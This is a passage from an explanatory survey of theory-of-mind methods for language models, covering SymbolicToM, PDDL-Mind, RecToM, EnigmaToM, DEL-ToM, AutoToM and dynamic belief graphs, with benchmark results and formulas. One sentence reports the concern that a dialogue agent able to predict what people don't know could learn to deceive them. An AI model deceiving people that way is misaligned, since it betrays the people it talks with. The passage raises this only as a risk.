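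RecToM, a later system described in *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), does something like this. For a question about what Elizabeth thinks Isabella thinks Jacob thinks, it builds Elizabeth's view of the story, then Isabella's view from within Elizabeth's, then Jacob's from within that. A fourth-order question takes four such views, however many characters there are. However, a language model has to redo much of the work for each question. With GPT-5.4, RecToM used about 6,600 tokens (pieces of text) per question on a set of higher-order stories called Hi-ToM, eleven times as many as ordinary step-by-step reasoning. A system following a long conversation might do better to update its graphs as it goes.

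### Repairing ToMi

Sclar and colleagues tested SymbolicToM on ToMi, a set of machine-generated false-belief stories, after finding that some of the stories confuse human readers too. In one, Oliver and Ethan are in the front yard and an object is in the basket. Ethan goes to the kitchen, and Oliver then moves the object to another container. The question is where Ethan thinks the object is.

ToMi's answer is the basket. When the object was a hat and the other container was a box, 80% of people agreed, but only 20% agreed when the object was an apple and the other container was a pantry. Pantries are usually in or near kitchens, so readers assumed that Ethan was standing next to the pantry and saw the apple arrive. Only twenty people took part, so the percentages are rough, but ToMi was designed on the assumption that the choice of nouns makes no difference.

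The underlying problem is that the story leaves out where the containers are. The reader has to infer that the basket is in the front yard because Oliver is there and takes something out of it, and has to know that ToMi's stories include every move a character makes between rooms. This takes several steps of reasoning unrelated to anyone's beliefs. Sclar and colleagues therefore added sentences such as "The basket is in the front yard" wherever a container first matters. They also corrected some wrong labels on second-order questions.

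*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023) similarly criticises ToMi for not clearly defining what each character can perceive. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), however, compares ToMi favourably with ToM-k, a simpler collection that contains only standard false-belief stories. ToMi also contains altered stories in which the usual answer is wrong, and models scored lower on it.

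### Results on ToMi

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each type of question, first for the language model alone and then with SymbolicToM. "Reality" questions ask where the object is, and "memory" questions ask where it was at the beginning. Curie and Davinci are both versions of GPT-3, and Davinci is the larger one. The last two rows are for models trained on ToMi.

| Model | First-order, true belief | First-order, false belief | Second-order, true belief | Second-order, false belief | Reality | Memory | Average |
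|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Curie | 42 → 77 | 35 → 82 | 26 → 73 | 26 → 89 | 69 → 61 | 86 → 99 | 47.3 → 80.2 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 75 → 96 | 25 → 96 | 14 → 93 | 26 → 90 | 86 → 77 | 98 → 98 | 54.0 → 91.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76 → 97 | 66 → 95 | 2 → 99 | 9 → 87 | 100 → 98 | 80 → 99 | 55.5 → 95.8 |
| GPT-4 | 83 → 98 | 73 → 94 | 36 → 98 | 64 → 89 | 100 → 94 | 100 → 100 | 76.0 → 95.5 |
| GPT-3 Curie, trained on ToMi | 95 | 99 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.5 |
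| Textual Time Travel | 84 | 100 | 82 | 88 | 100 | 100 | 92.3 |

SymbolicToM raised Davinci's average by 38 points, to 92%. It helped all four models on every type of belief question, and the gains were largest on second-order questions.

Reality questions are the exception, as all four models did worse on them. Flan-T5-XXL, a Google model, dropped the most, from 63% to 13%. After filtering, a story often mentions only one container, and this model then tended to answer with the room instead of the container. The final filter accounts for part of the drop. Without it, Flan-T5-XXL scored 44% on reality questions, though it did worse on beliefs. GPT-4's overall average rose to 99.5% without the filter.

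GPT-3 worked out the resulting states for all the models in the main experiments, so some of them had help building their graphs. That help doesn't seem to explain the gains, because two small LLaMA models from Meta did even better when they handled this step themselves, with a few worked examples in the prompt.

### Trained models on altered stories

Models trained on ToMi still did better on it than SymbolicToM. Sclar and colleagues suspected that these models had learned ToMi's few story patterns, so they wrote three new sets of 100 stories using the same kinds of sentences.

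In the first set, two people go through a false-belief episode in one room, then another in a second room with a different object. The second set has three people and follows the pattern of the story with Carol. In the third, one object passes through four containers, and the second person arrives just before the first person leaves. The researchers ran these tests only once, after they finished developing SymbolicToM.

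| Model | Two episodes | Three people | Four containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Curie | 37 | 39 | 57 |
| GPT-3 Curie with SymbolicToM | 84 | 81 | 73 |
| GPT-3 Curie, trained on ToMi | 51 | 68 | 32 |
| Textual Time Travel | 49 | 65 | 78 |
| GPT-4 | 58 | 62 | 97 |
| GPT-4 with SymbolicToM | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three rows for Curie make the fairest comparison, because the underlying model is the same. On ToMi, the trained Curie scored 18 points higher than Curie with SymbolicToM. On the new stories it scored 13 to 41 points lower, and on the four-container stories it did worse than Curie with no training. Textual Time Travel had its lowest score on the two-episode stories, possibly because it looks for a single moment when the person left, whereas the people in these stories leave two rooms at different times.

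Some of SymbolicToM's gains here are less impressive than they look. It raised GPT-3.5's score on the two-episode stories from 1% to 100%, but GPT-3.5 had scored so low because it kept replying that the text didn't contain the answer.

The researchers also asked third-order questions about the three-person stories. GPT-4 scored 26% alone and 100% with SymbolicToM, although the graphs went only to depth two. The test is easier than it sounds because six of the eight questions for each story involve the person who left first, and the answer to all six is the original container. A system that always named that container would score 75%, close to the trained Curie model's 76%.

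An audit of eight datasets by Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, supports the suspicion about ToMi. They report that two rules reach 75% on it without tracking anyone's beliefs. One rule is to answer questions containing "really" or "now" with the object's last container, and the other is to answer questions about the beginning with the first container.

Sclar and colleagues concluded that researchers should combine existing language models with symbolic methods rather than train models for the task. Sclar later helped develop a different approach in *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024), which uses a search program to generate more varied and difficult stories. Training on these stories improved scores on established tests by up to 29 points. But when Zhong and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on them, its score on the same kind of story rose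 from 49.5% to over 93%, while its score on Hi-ToM fell from 38.5% to below 33%. They found that two simple rules could answer 87% of the questions in the training set.

Zhong and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train models on datasets where they had found no such shortcuts, rewarding correct answers that followed written reasoning. These models also improved on datasets they hadn't trained on. The 2023 results are therefore good evidence against training on ToMi but much weaker evidence against training in general.

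### Other ways to say the same thing

Sclar and colleagues built another test, ParaphrasedToMi, by having GPT-3 reword every type of sentence in ToMi and removing the paraphrases they judged incorrect. Characters sidle, slither or bound into rooms and stow, hide or shove objects into containers. Textual Time Travel's average fell by 54 points. The trained Curie model lost 40 points on false-belief questions but stayed close to its earlier performance on the rest.

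SymbolicToM lost accuracy too, though it still greatly improved the language models' answers about beliefs. Its weakness is that each step relies on the one before. If the system misses that a flowery sentence contradicts an old edge, the graph places the celery in both the basket and the box. If it extracts the wrong triple, it may also identify the wrong witnesses.

Some of the difficulty comes from the paraphrases. The list of ways to say that someone entered the kitchen includes "approached the kitchen" and "came by the kitchen", but a person can do either without going in or seeing what is inside. Other paraphrases are accurate but hard to interpret. The only sign that Oliver has left the bedroom may be that he "took off from" it, and the answer depends on recognising that this means he left.

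### A prediction about scale

Sclar and colleagues hypothesized in their abstract that "simply scaling up models will not imbue them with theory of mind". They thought that theory of mind was inherently symbolic, and that models could learn little of it from ordinary stories, which seldom spell out who knows what. This was a reasonable view in early 2023. GPT-4, the largest model they tested, answered only 36% of second-order true-belief questions correctly without SymbolicToM.

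On tests of this type, the prediction has not held up well. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reports that GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek's R1 answered every first- and second-order Sally-Anne question correctly without help. However, developers had not only made these models larger but also trained them to reason before answering. Rewording still caused errors in an earlier reasoning model, o1-preview, which answered all the false-belief questions in ParaphrasedToMi correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones, according to *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025).

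An explicit record can still help with deeper nesting. On Hi-ToM, whose questions go up to fourth order, GPT-5.4 scored 78% with step-by-step reasoning and 100% with RecToM. When Lei and colleagues kept the nested views but replaced the explicit states with lists of the events each character had observed, the score fell to 93%. Letting the language model update the states, instead of a program, made no difference. At least with a strong model, having explicit states seems to matter more than whether a program or the language model updates them. Hi-ToM isn't an ideal test, though. Zhong and colleagues found that one can answer 95% of its questions by naming where the object was when the outermost believer left.

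Merely asking a small model for a symbolic record achieves less. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested a prompt based on SymbolicToM with Llama-3.1-8B. The model's score on Hi-ToM rose from 41.4% to 47.5%. Showing it a few answered questions about related stories raised the score to 60.3%.

### Being there and seeing

SymbolicToM assumes that a story relates events in the order they happen. If the narrator mentions at the end that Alice had looked through the window before Bob moved the celery, the system will treat her glance as the latest event. Sclar and colleagues suggest that a model for assigning times to events could help.

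A more basic assumption is that everyone in a place witnesses whatever happens there. This works in ToMi because the places are rooms and everyone in them pays attention. It fails for larger places, and the authors give the example that someone in the USA doesn't witness everything that happens in the country. The rule would also count someone asleep in a room as a witness. The authors propose giving a language model the chain of edges between an event and a person and asking whether that person would have noticed the event, but they had no suitable stories to test this on.

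Using connected components causes further difficulties. The rule follows edges whatever they mean, so an edge recording that Alice dislikes celery would connect her to the room she has left unless the program keeps opinions out of the search for witnesses. SymbolicToM also credits a character who enters a room with knowing everything in that component, including what is inside a closed box. If Alice came back, her belief graph would include the celery's location before she had opened anything.

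Second-order graphs are also reliable only when witnesses are aware of each other. Suppose Alice pretends to leave but watches from behind a curtain. She and Bob are both in the room, so the system updates all four graphs when he moves the celery. It correctly records that Alice knows about the box, but wrongly records that Bob thinks she knows. This happens because SymbolicToM uses the global graph to find witnesses, but what Bob thinks Alice saw depends on where he thinks she is. RecToM instead determines what the second character can observe from within the first character's view, as this case requires.

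Working out who was present for what is even harder in conversations. Lei and colleagues also tested RecToM on FANToM, the set of conversations in which people come and go. Some of its mistakes occurred because the language model treated a person who had heard only the end of a discussion as if they had heard all of it.

### When characters talk

ToMi's characters never speak to one another, so these results don't show how SymbolicToM would handle a conversation. An appendix to the paper sketches an approach in which the system would store what a person says in the graphs of those who heard it. The global graph would leave speech out because it holds only what can be observed, and words can't be observed after they are spoken.

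That wouldn't be enough for lies. Suppose Bob moves the celery to the box, then phones Alice and tells her it is in the fridge. If she believes him, three of the four graphs should change, all except Bob's own. Alice now thinks the celery is in the fridge and that Bob thinks so too, and Bob thinks she believes it. If the system counts both of them as having heard the claim, it will update all four graphs and record Bob as believing his own lie. If it counts only Alice, it will miss that Bob now expects her to look in the fridge. If Alice sees through the lie, only Bob's graph of her beliefs should put the celery in the fridge.

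The graphs also can't represent doubt. An edge is either present or absent, and there are no negative edges. If Alice opens the basket and finds it empty, the system can delete celery –in→ basket from her graph, but it can't record that she has ruled the basket out. Her graph is then the same as that of someone who never knew where the celery was, though the two would probably say quite different things to Bob.

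To meet the fourth condition, a dialogue agent would also have to use the graphs to decide what to say, but SymbolicToM only answers questions about a story. The paper mentions this use mainly as a risk, since an agent that can predict what people don't know could learn to deceive them.

Later systems model some forms of speech. RecToM lets one character tell another something in private, and rules supplied with the task determine how the listener's beliefs change. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes PDDL-Mind, which treats asking and telling as actions and records who has heard which utterance.

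## PDDL-Mind: tracking the state in a planning language

SymbolicToM asks a language model for the result of each event as it goes through a story, so one wrong answer can cause errors in the later graphs. PDDL-Mind, which Yi and colleagues presented in 2026, instead uses rules that people wrote in advance. A language model translates the story into a planning language, and an ordinary program then computes where everything is and what each character has seen and heard. The language model uses the result to answer the question. Yi and colleagues built the system mainly to diagnose benchmarks. They argue that if a model does much better once a program tracks events for it, the benchmark was mostly testing the ability to track events.

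### One action in the planning language

Planning programs use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998, to describe what an agent can do. A "domain" file defines the types of things that exist, the facts that can be true of them and the actions that change those facts. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are true afterwards.

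Suppose Alice comes back for her celery and lifts the lid of the basket. In a simplified version of PDDL-Mind's notation, this is:

```
action:         open(Alice, basket, room)
preconditions:  at(Alice, room)
                in(basket, room)
effects:        is-open(basket)
                for every object o in the basket: seen(Alice, o, room)
```

The program can apply this rule without any information about what a basket is. The rule also avoids one of SymbolicToM's mistakes, treating anyone who enters a room as knowing what its closed containers hold.

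The domain has four types of thing: agents, locations, objects and utterances. Its seven actions are move, open, close, grab, drop, ask and tell, although the domain file printed in the paper has "hear" instead of "ask". The tell action adds the utterance to the "heard" list of everyone present. A conversation counts as a location, so when Kailey goes for coffee during the talk about Linda's dog, she leaves that location and the words "golden retriever" are not added to her list.

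### From text to trace to answer

In one story from Yi and colleagues' tests, Karen is in a kitchen. She walks to the fridge, opens and closes it, then opens and closes the microwave. The question is whether she has been trying to get a bag of chips or a remote control.

PDDL-Mind calls the language model three times. In the first call, the model lists the people and things in the story and describes the initial state. In the second, it translates the story into a sequence of actions. The program then goes through the actions in order. If an action's preconditions hold, it applies the effects, and if not, it skips the action and leaves the state as it was. For Karen, the model's first action was a move from the kitchen to the fridge. The program skipped it, since a fridge is not a room, and produced this trace:

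| Action | New on Karen's "seen" list |
|---|---|
| (start) | fridge, kitchen table, microwave |
| opens the fridge | two dish bowls, a bottle of wine |
| closes the fridge | – |
| opens the microwave | salmon, a condiment bottle, chips |
| closes the microwave | – |

In the third call, the model receives the trace and the question, and reasons step by step to an answer. The right answer is the remote control, because Karen saw the chips and left them. The trace was correct, but GPT-4o reasoned from it incorrectly. It noted that she might be looking for something else, then chose the chips on the grounds that nothing she did was connected with a remote control.

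### Three benchmarks

Karen's story comes from the benchmark that Jin, Wu and colleagues introduced in *MMToM-QA* (2024). It consists of 134 videos of a simulated person looking for things at home, with text descriptions and 600 two-choice questions. PDDL-Mind uses only the text. Half the questions are about beliefs and half about goals. In one belief question, Elizabeth is about to open the fridge, and the task is to decide whether she thinks there is wine in it, supposing she wants wine. She presumably thinks so, whether or not the fridge contains any. The answer follows from what she is doing, whereas in the celery test it follows from what Alice has witnessed.

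GPT-4 answered only 12% of these belief questions correctly from the text when the fridge or cupboard did not contain what the person wanted. It got 2.7% of questions like Karen's right, and SymbolicToM with GPT-4 got none right. People scored 82.5% overall from the text alone and 93.0% when they also had the video. Jin and colleagues also built BIP-ALM, which uses Bayesian inverse planning to infer a person's beliefs and goals by finding which ones would have made their actions likely. The better version of BIP-ALM scored 71.7% on text, against 48.0% for GPT-4.

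FANToM, the source of Kailey's story, has about 10,000 questions on 256 conversations written by a version of GPT-3. In the conversations, people leave for reasons such as an expiring parking meter and later come back. For each fact that someone missed, Kim and colleagues ask questions in six ways. They ask what breed Kailey would think the dog is, once with a free answer and once with two options. They also ask who could answer "What breed is Linda's dog?" and who knows that Linda has a golden retriever. They ask each of these once for a list and once as a series of yes-or-no questions.

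Anyone who has kept track of who heard what should get all six questions right. In 2023, one version of GPT-4 answered 73% of the two-option belief questions correctly, but only 38% of those that required a list of who could answer. Not counting free-form answers, it got every question right for 12% of the facts, compared with 87.5% for students.

MuMA-ToM, from 2025, has 900 examples in which several people both act and talk, with questions about what they believe and want. Human participants score 93.5%.

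### Results by model

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three language models. "Reasoning only" means the model reasons step by step from the original text. DWM ("discrete world models") splits the text into chunks and has the language model itself describe the state after each one.

| Model | Method | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Reasoning only | 54.2 | 58.9 | 46.4 |
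| | DWM | 31.7 | 58.5 | 69.8 |
| | PDDL-Mind | 74.5 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o | Reasoning only | 61.4 | 41.8 | 45.3 |
| | DWM | 36.0 | 63.2 | 70.9 |
| | PDDL-Mind | 88.3 | 88.8 | 78.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Reasoning only | 69.4 | 58.6 | 40.5 |
| | DWM | 66.6 | 86.1 | 61.9 |
| | PDDL-Mind | 90.9 | 88.6 | 79.3 |

PDDL-Mind has the best average for every model on every benchmark. AutoToM, the strongest earlier system on MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM, builds a probabilistic model of the person for each question and refines it while the answer remains uncertain. It scored 83.0% on MMToM-QA and 81.4% on MuMA-ToM, generally with many more calls to a language model than PDDL-Mind.

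With GPT-4o or Claude, PDDL-Mind also does better on MMToM-QA than people given only the text. On FANToM, it is further behind people than Yi and colleagues suggest. They treat the students' 87.5% as an average over questions, but it is the stricter score, which requires getting every type of question right. On individual question types the students scored between 90.6% and 93.8%, so PDDL-Mind trails them by more than ten points.

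On MMToM-QA, most of the improvement is on questions about goals. GPT-4o rose from 43.5% to 85.7% on goals and from 85.3% to 91.0% on beliefs. Claude rose from 51.5% to 89.0% on goals and slipped from 93.3% to 92.7% on beliefs. The "seen" list helps greatly with goals because in two of the benchmark's four kinds of goal question, the right answer is the object that the person has not yet seen. On MuMA-ToM, GPT-4o also improved a lot on beliefs, from 57.8% to 88.7%.

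### Is belief reasoning mostly state tracking?

Yi and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out where the gains come from. In one variant, GPT-4o translates the story into actions but no program executes them. In another, GPT-4o has to write the planning domain itself before translating the story.

| GPT-4o with | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 61.4 | 41.8 | 45.3 |
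| A domain of its own | 74.9 | 78.9 | 69.7 |
| The given domain, no execution | 77.4 | 79.6 | 74.7 |
| Full PDDL-Mind | 88.3 | 88.8 | 80.0 |

(The paper gives the full system's score on FANToM as 80.0 here and 78.5 in its comparison of models.)

Translating the prose into a clean list of events accounts for more of the gain than execution does. On MMToM-QA, translation alone adds 16 points and execution adds another 11. On MuMA-ToM, translation adds 38 and execution another 9.

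When models had to invent the domain themselves, they scored 10 to 13 points lower than with the full system, and GPT-4o did slightly worse than with no execution at all. A wrong rule causes errors every time it applies. Yi and colleagues classify this as a failure to work out how the world changes rather than a failure to reason about beliefs. That seems fair, but the failure limits what PDDL-Mind could do outside a benchmark, where nobody will have written the rules beforehand.

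They also inspected 40 of the full system's wrong answers with GPT-4o, 20 each from MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM. In 13 cases the trace was wrong or incomplete. In the other 27 the trace was correct, but the model reasoned badly from it, as it did about Karen.

One of the faulty traces came from a story in which David opens and closes a kitchen cabinet and is about to open the next one. The model had labelled the first cabinet as a location, so the program accepted a move from the kitchen to the cabinet. It then rejected every later action, presumably because David was no longer in the kitchen, and his list contained nothing from any cabinet. Checking preconditions therefore keeps a trace consistent with the rules, but not necessarily with the story. The program can accept a wrong action that happens to be legal, and an earlier mistake can make it drop a correct one without warning.

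GPT-4o still got about 12% of questions wrong on these two benchmarks. If two thirds of those errors come from reasoning about beliefs and goals, such reasoning errors affect only about 8% of all questions. Yi and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks mainly penalise models for unreliable parsing and state tracking. The evidence for this is good on MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM but weaker on FANToM, where a fifth of the answers were still wrong and the researchers didn't inspect any of those errors.

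Whether belief reasoning is mostly state tracking depends on what the state includes. PDDL-Mind's state includes what each person has seen and heard, and its rules update this according to who witnessed each event. In the celery test, a program that works out that Alice missed the move has already done a good part of the reasoning about her beliefs. So the result could equally well mean that identifying witnesses is the hard part of tracking beliefs, and that it becomes easy once someone has written suitable rules.

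Those rules also suit stories with a few plain verbs. Yi and colleagues give "hide" as a harder case, because a program might have to represent how much someone minds being found out in order to compute what changes when they hide something. They recommend that future benchmarks include questions that stay difficult even when the model has a correct trace.

### What the trace leaves out

Standard PDDL can't express what someone believes. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) adds an operator for this, so that "Alice believes the celery is in the basket" can be true even when the celery is in the box. PDDL-Mind instead records what people have seen and heard, and the language model has to infer what they believe.

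This helps with lies. If Bob tells Alice that the celery is in the fridge, the trace records that she heard him say it, and the model can still infer whether she believes him. SymbolicToM has to add an edge to someone's belief graph, which already treats the claim as something that person believes.

But the record captures little of the celery story. In the printed domain file, a "seen" entry gives a location but not a container. Alice's list would contain "celery, room" from the start, and that entry would stay the same after she found the celery in the box. The list also doesn't change when she opens the basket and finds it empty. The model would have to work out from the order of events that she expected the celery to be in the basket.

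PDDL-Mind keeps separate lists for different people and limits them to what each could have learned. It has no explicit entry for a false belief and no lists for second-order beliefs, such as what Bob thinks Alice has seen. Like SymbolicToM, it only answers questions, so its records don't affect how an agent treats Alice.

### Masks, possible worlds and nested views

Other recent systems also track events separately from producing the final answer, and they deal with second-order beliefs more directly. *EnigmaToM* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses scene graphs, which record where each event took place. One graph covers the whole story, and each character has another that shows the events from their position. Events the character could not observe connect to an empty node, which acts as a mask. To find out what Bob thinks Alice believes, the system applies Bob's mask to the full story, then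 Alice's, and gives the language model the events that remain. A story with five characters needs six graphs, whatever the order of the question. By Xu and colleagues' count, which leaves out chains that repeat a name, SymbolicToM could need 205 graphs to cover every order up to the fourth.

A language model supplies the locations. One version uses a small model trained on 25,600 changes of state from how-to articles, and another prompts an ordinary model. The system also adds details about the state of important objects to the text.

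The prompted version raised GPT-4o's score on Hi-ToM, the stories with questions up to fourth order, from 52.1% to 73.3%. The gain came from the masks, since the score fell to 44.2% without them. Removing only the added details raised the score slightly, to 75.1%, but the details did help on FANToM, where useful facts are scattered through long conversations.

Since a mask only removes events, the order of the names makes no difference, so what Bob thinks Alice believes comes out the same as what Alice thinks Bob believes. This is correct in the celery story, where both answers are "basket". It is wrong when Alice watches from behind a curtain, because neither mask then removes the move. SymbolicToM also fails in this case.

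Dynamic epistemic logic can represent that case. It describes beliefs by means of possible worlds, and a person believes whatever is true in all the worlds they consider possible:

$$\mathcal{M}, w \models B_a\varphi \quad\text{iff}\quad \mathcal{M}, v \models \varphi \ \text{ for every } v \text{ with } w R_a v$$

Here $w$ is the actual world in the model $\mathcal{M}$, $B_a\varphi$ means that person $a$ believes $\varphi$, and $w R_a v$ means that in $w$, $a$ considers $v$ possible. People can also be wrong about what is happening, so events have the same kind of relation. When Bob moves the celery while Alice is outside, the actual event is $e$, the move. Bob considers only $e$ possible, while Alice considers only $f$ possible, in which nothing happens.

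An update pairs worlds with events. A person considers the pair $(v, f)$ possible from $(w, e)$ if they considered $v$ possible from $w$ and $f$ possible from $e$. The celery story starts with a single world $w$, where the celery is in the basket, and the update produces two:

- $(w, e)$, the actual world, where the celery is in the box
- $(w, f)$, where it is still in the basket

In the actual world, Bob considers only that world possible, so he believes the celery is in the box. Alice considers only $(w, f)$ possible, so she believes it is in the basket. To find what Bob thinks Alice believes, we take the world Bob considers possible and then the world Alice considers possible from there, where the celery is again in the basket. If Alice is behind the curtain, the model needs another event, in which she sees the move but Bob thinks she misses it.

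In *DEL-ToM*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) use this logic to train a checker, but not when answering questions. They generated 20,000 stories, had GPT-4o-mini reason through them one event at a time, and used the logic to label each step as right or wrong. The checker, a language model with 8 billion parameters, learned from these labels to score steps. To answer a question, a small model writes up to 1,024 chains of reasoning, and the system picks the answer whose supporting chains have the highest total score.

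This raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B on Hi-ToM from 47.4% to 81.0%. Taking the most common answer without using the checker did not help. The checker was trained on stories from Hi-ToM's own generator, so the test stories resembled its training data, and Wu and colleagues report the best of several ways of combining the scores. The gains were usually smaller on false-belief stories written by people. For example, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 84.4% to 89.4%.

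RecToM, the system from *Mind the Perspective*, builds one person's view of the story inside another's. Lei and colleagues represent a view as a series of states, one for each event. Alice's view copies the state when she is present and keeps her last state while she is away, unless she learns something, for example because someone tells her. They use a language model to infer what each person can observe.

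Lei and colleagues prove that these views obey KD45, the usual logic of belief. For instance, nobody believes both a statement and its opposite, and people are right about their own beliefs. The proof relies on the fact that building Alice's view from her own view changes nothing. A view can still be wrong, because the language model can misjudge what someone heard.

On FANToM's belief questions, RecToM raised GPT-5.4's score from 88.0% to 97.5%. This gain is much smaller than those Yi and colleagues obtained with older models, mostly because GPT-5.4 needs less help. A poorly chosen method can even lower such a model's score. When Lei and colleagues ran SymbolicToM with GPT-5.4 on Hi-ToM, it scored 69.8%, eight points lower than GPT-5.4 using its own step-by-step reasoning, mainly because SymbolicToM mishandled what the characters told one another.

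## Dynamic belief graphs: probabilities over beliefs that affect one another

SymbolicToM and PDDL-Mind mostly track where things are and who has seen them. That suits the celery story, but someone deciding whether to flee a wildfire acts on beliefs such as "my home is in danger" and "I might be injured". People hold these beliefs with varying confidence, and holding one makes the other more likely. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (Chen, Cova and colleagues, 2026) represents such beliefs as a graph. Each node is a proposition a person may believe, whereas the nodes in GATA's graph were entities in a game. Each edge shows how strongly two beliefs support or weaken each other. The model learns from people's observations and actions, without labels for their beliefs.

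### Working backwards from actions

The model builds on Bayesian inverse planning, the method that BIP-ALM applied to people looking for things at home. Planning runs from beliefs and goals to actions: Alice wants the celery, thinks it is in the basket and walks to the basket. Inverse planning starts from the walk and works back to the beliefs and goals behind it. For a belief $b$, a goal $g$ and an action $a$, Bayes' rule gives

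$$P(b, g \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b, g)\, P(b, g)$$

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice watched through the window as Bob moved the celery to the box. There is also a 50% chance that she wants the celery and a 50% chance that she wants carrots, which she knows are in the basket. 90% of the time, she walks to the place where she expects to find what she wants. The observer now sees her walk to the basket.

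| Alice wants | She thinks the celery is in | Probability before | Chance of walking to the basket | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| celery | basket | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| celery | box | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| carrots | basket | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| carrots | box | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.32 |

The probability that she thinks the celery is in the basket rises from 50% to 64%. If the observer knew that she wanted the celery, it would rise to 90%. An action is therefore weaker evidence of a belief when the goal is also uncertain, so the method infers both together. The method also works for false beliefs because, as *Who Knows What* (2026) points out, an action can be rational given a belief that doesn't match the world.

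The fuller version also takes account of what Alice could have seen. With $s_t$ for the state of the world and $o_t$ for her observation of it, her belief at time $t$ has the probability

$$P(b_t \mid s_t, a_t) \propto \sum_{g,\, o_t,\, b_{t-1}} P(g)\, P(b_{t-1})\, P(o_t \mid s_t)\, P(b_t \mid b_{t-1}, o_t)\, P(a_t \mid b_t, g)$$

The term $P(o_t \mid s_t)$ limits her observations to what was visible from where she was, and $P(b_t \mid b_{t-1}, o_t)$ updates her earlier belief to fit what she observed. If she was out of the room, her belief stays as it was.

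### AutoToM: letting a language model fill in the probabilities

Researchers using this method traditionally listed the possible beliefs and goals by hand and specified every probability. That is feasible for a small grid of rooms but not for an arbitrary story. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to extract the states, actions and utterances from the story, propose a few hypotheses for each unknown, and estimate each probability in the formula. It then combines the estimates with ordinary arithmetic.

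AutoToM also decides what to include. It starts with the latest moment in the story and as few mental variables as possible, and scores the resulting model $M$ on a question $q$ by

$$U(M, q) = -H\big(P(q \mid X)\big) - \alpha |M|$$

Here $X$ is the observed evidence, $H$ is the entropy of the answer (high when the probabilities are spread out), $|M|$ is the number of mental variables and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for each. If the score is too low, AutoToM adds a variable such as a goal or a belief, or goes back one more step in the story.

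In one test story, a florist, Kavya, sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The first model contains the state of the roses, her observation and her belief, but its estimate of whether she noticed the damage is uncertain. Her behaviour is evidence that she didn't, since she probably wouldn't use roses she believed were ruined.

In the paper's first version, AutoToM with GPT-4o averaged 80.9% on five benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. Adding earlier steps of the story only when needed took less computation and was more accurate than always using the whole story. AutoToM sometimes generates irrelevant hypotheses, and it sometimes estimates probabilities poorly when several hypotheses are similar.

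Chen and colleagues object that AutoToM treats beliefs as static, independent hypotheses. "Static" seems too strong, because AutoToM can carry a belief from one step to the next. But it takes its probabilities from a language model that has not learned from the people whose beliefs it estimates. It also normally weighs alternative answers, such as basket or box, whereas a resident in a wildfire can believe several of the relevant propositions at once.

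### An energy for each combination of beliefs

Chen and colleagues give each belief $b_i$ the value 1 if the person holds it and 0 if not. With $K$ beliefs there are $2^K$ combinations, and each has an energy:

$$E(\mathbf{b}) = -\sum_i \phi_i(b_i) - \sum_{i<j} \phi_{ij}(b_i, b_j), \qquad P(\mathbf{b}) = \frac{e^{-E(\mathbf{b})}}{Z}$$

The single term $\phi_i$ measures the support for belief $i$ on its own, and the pairwise term $\phi_{ij}$ measures how compatible beliefs $i$ and $j$ are. Lower energy means higher probability, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

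For example, suppose the belief "my home is in danger" has a single term of 1 and "I might be injured" has a single term of −1. Each single term counts only when the person holds that belief, and the pairwise term counts only when the person holds both. The table compares the case without a pairwise term to the case with a pairwise term of 1.5.

| The person believes | Weight, no link | Probability | Weight, link of 1.5 | Probability |
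|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.12 |
| only that the home is in danger | $e^{1}$ = 2.72 | 0.53 | 2.72 | 0.32 |
| only that they might be injured | $e^{-1}$ = 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| both | $e^{0}$ = 1 | 0.20 | $e^{1.5}$ = 4.48 | 0.52 |

The probability that the person fears injury, which is the sum of the last two rows, rises from 0.27 to 0.57. The probability that they fear for the home also rises, from 0.73 to 0.84, because the link has no direction. The link makes the two beliefs more likely to occur together but doesn't specify which one leads to the other.

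In the formula above, the pairwise terms are added, so a positive value encourages two beliefs to occur together, a negative value discourages it, and 0 has no effect. The paper instead says that a value above 1 encourages it and a value between 0 and 1 discourages it. That would be right if the value multiplied the weight of the combination, since multiplying by 1 changes nothing. But a link of 0.5 raises the fear of injury to 0.35, when by the paper's description it should lower it. The description matches the language model's prompt, in which a number above 1 means that two beliefs strengthen each other and a number below 1 means that they weaken each other. The mistake affects how to interpret the learned values but not the predictions, because training can give a term either sign.

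### Setting the terms with a language model

The terms come from a language model whose weights stay fixed. For each belief, a prompt puts the model in the resident's place, describes what the resident has observed, and asks whether the resident is likely to hold the belief. The system then uses the model's embedding of the question, which is a vector of numbers, rather than its answer.

It does this twice, once with a prompt in which the resident held the belief at the previous step and once with a prompt in which they didn't. It then mixes the two embeddings according to the probability $p_{t-1,i}$ that it gave the belief at that step:

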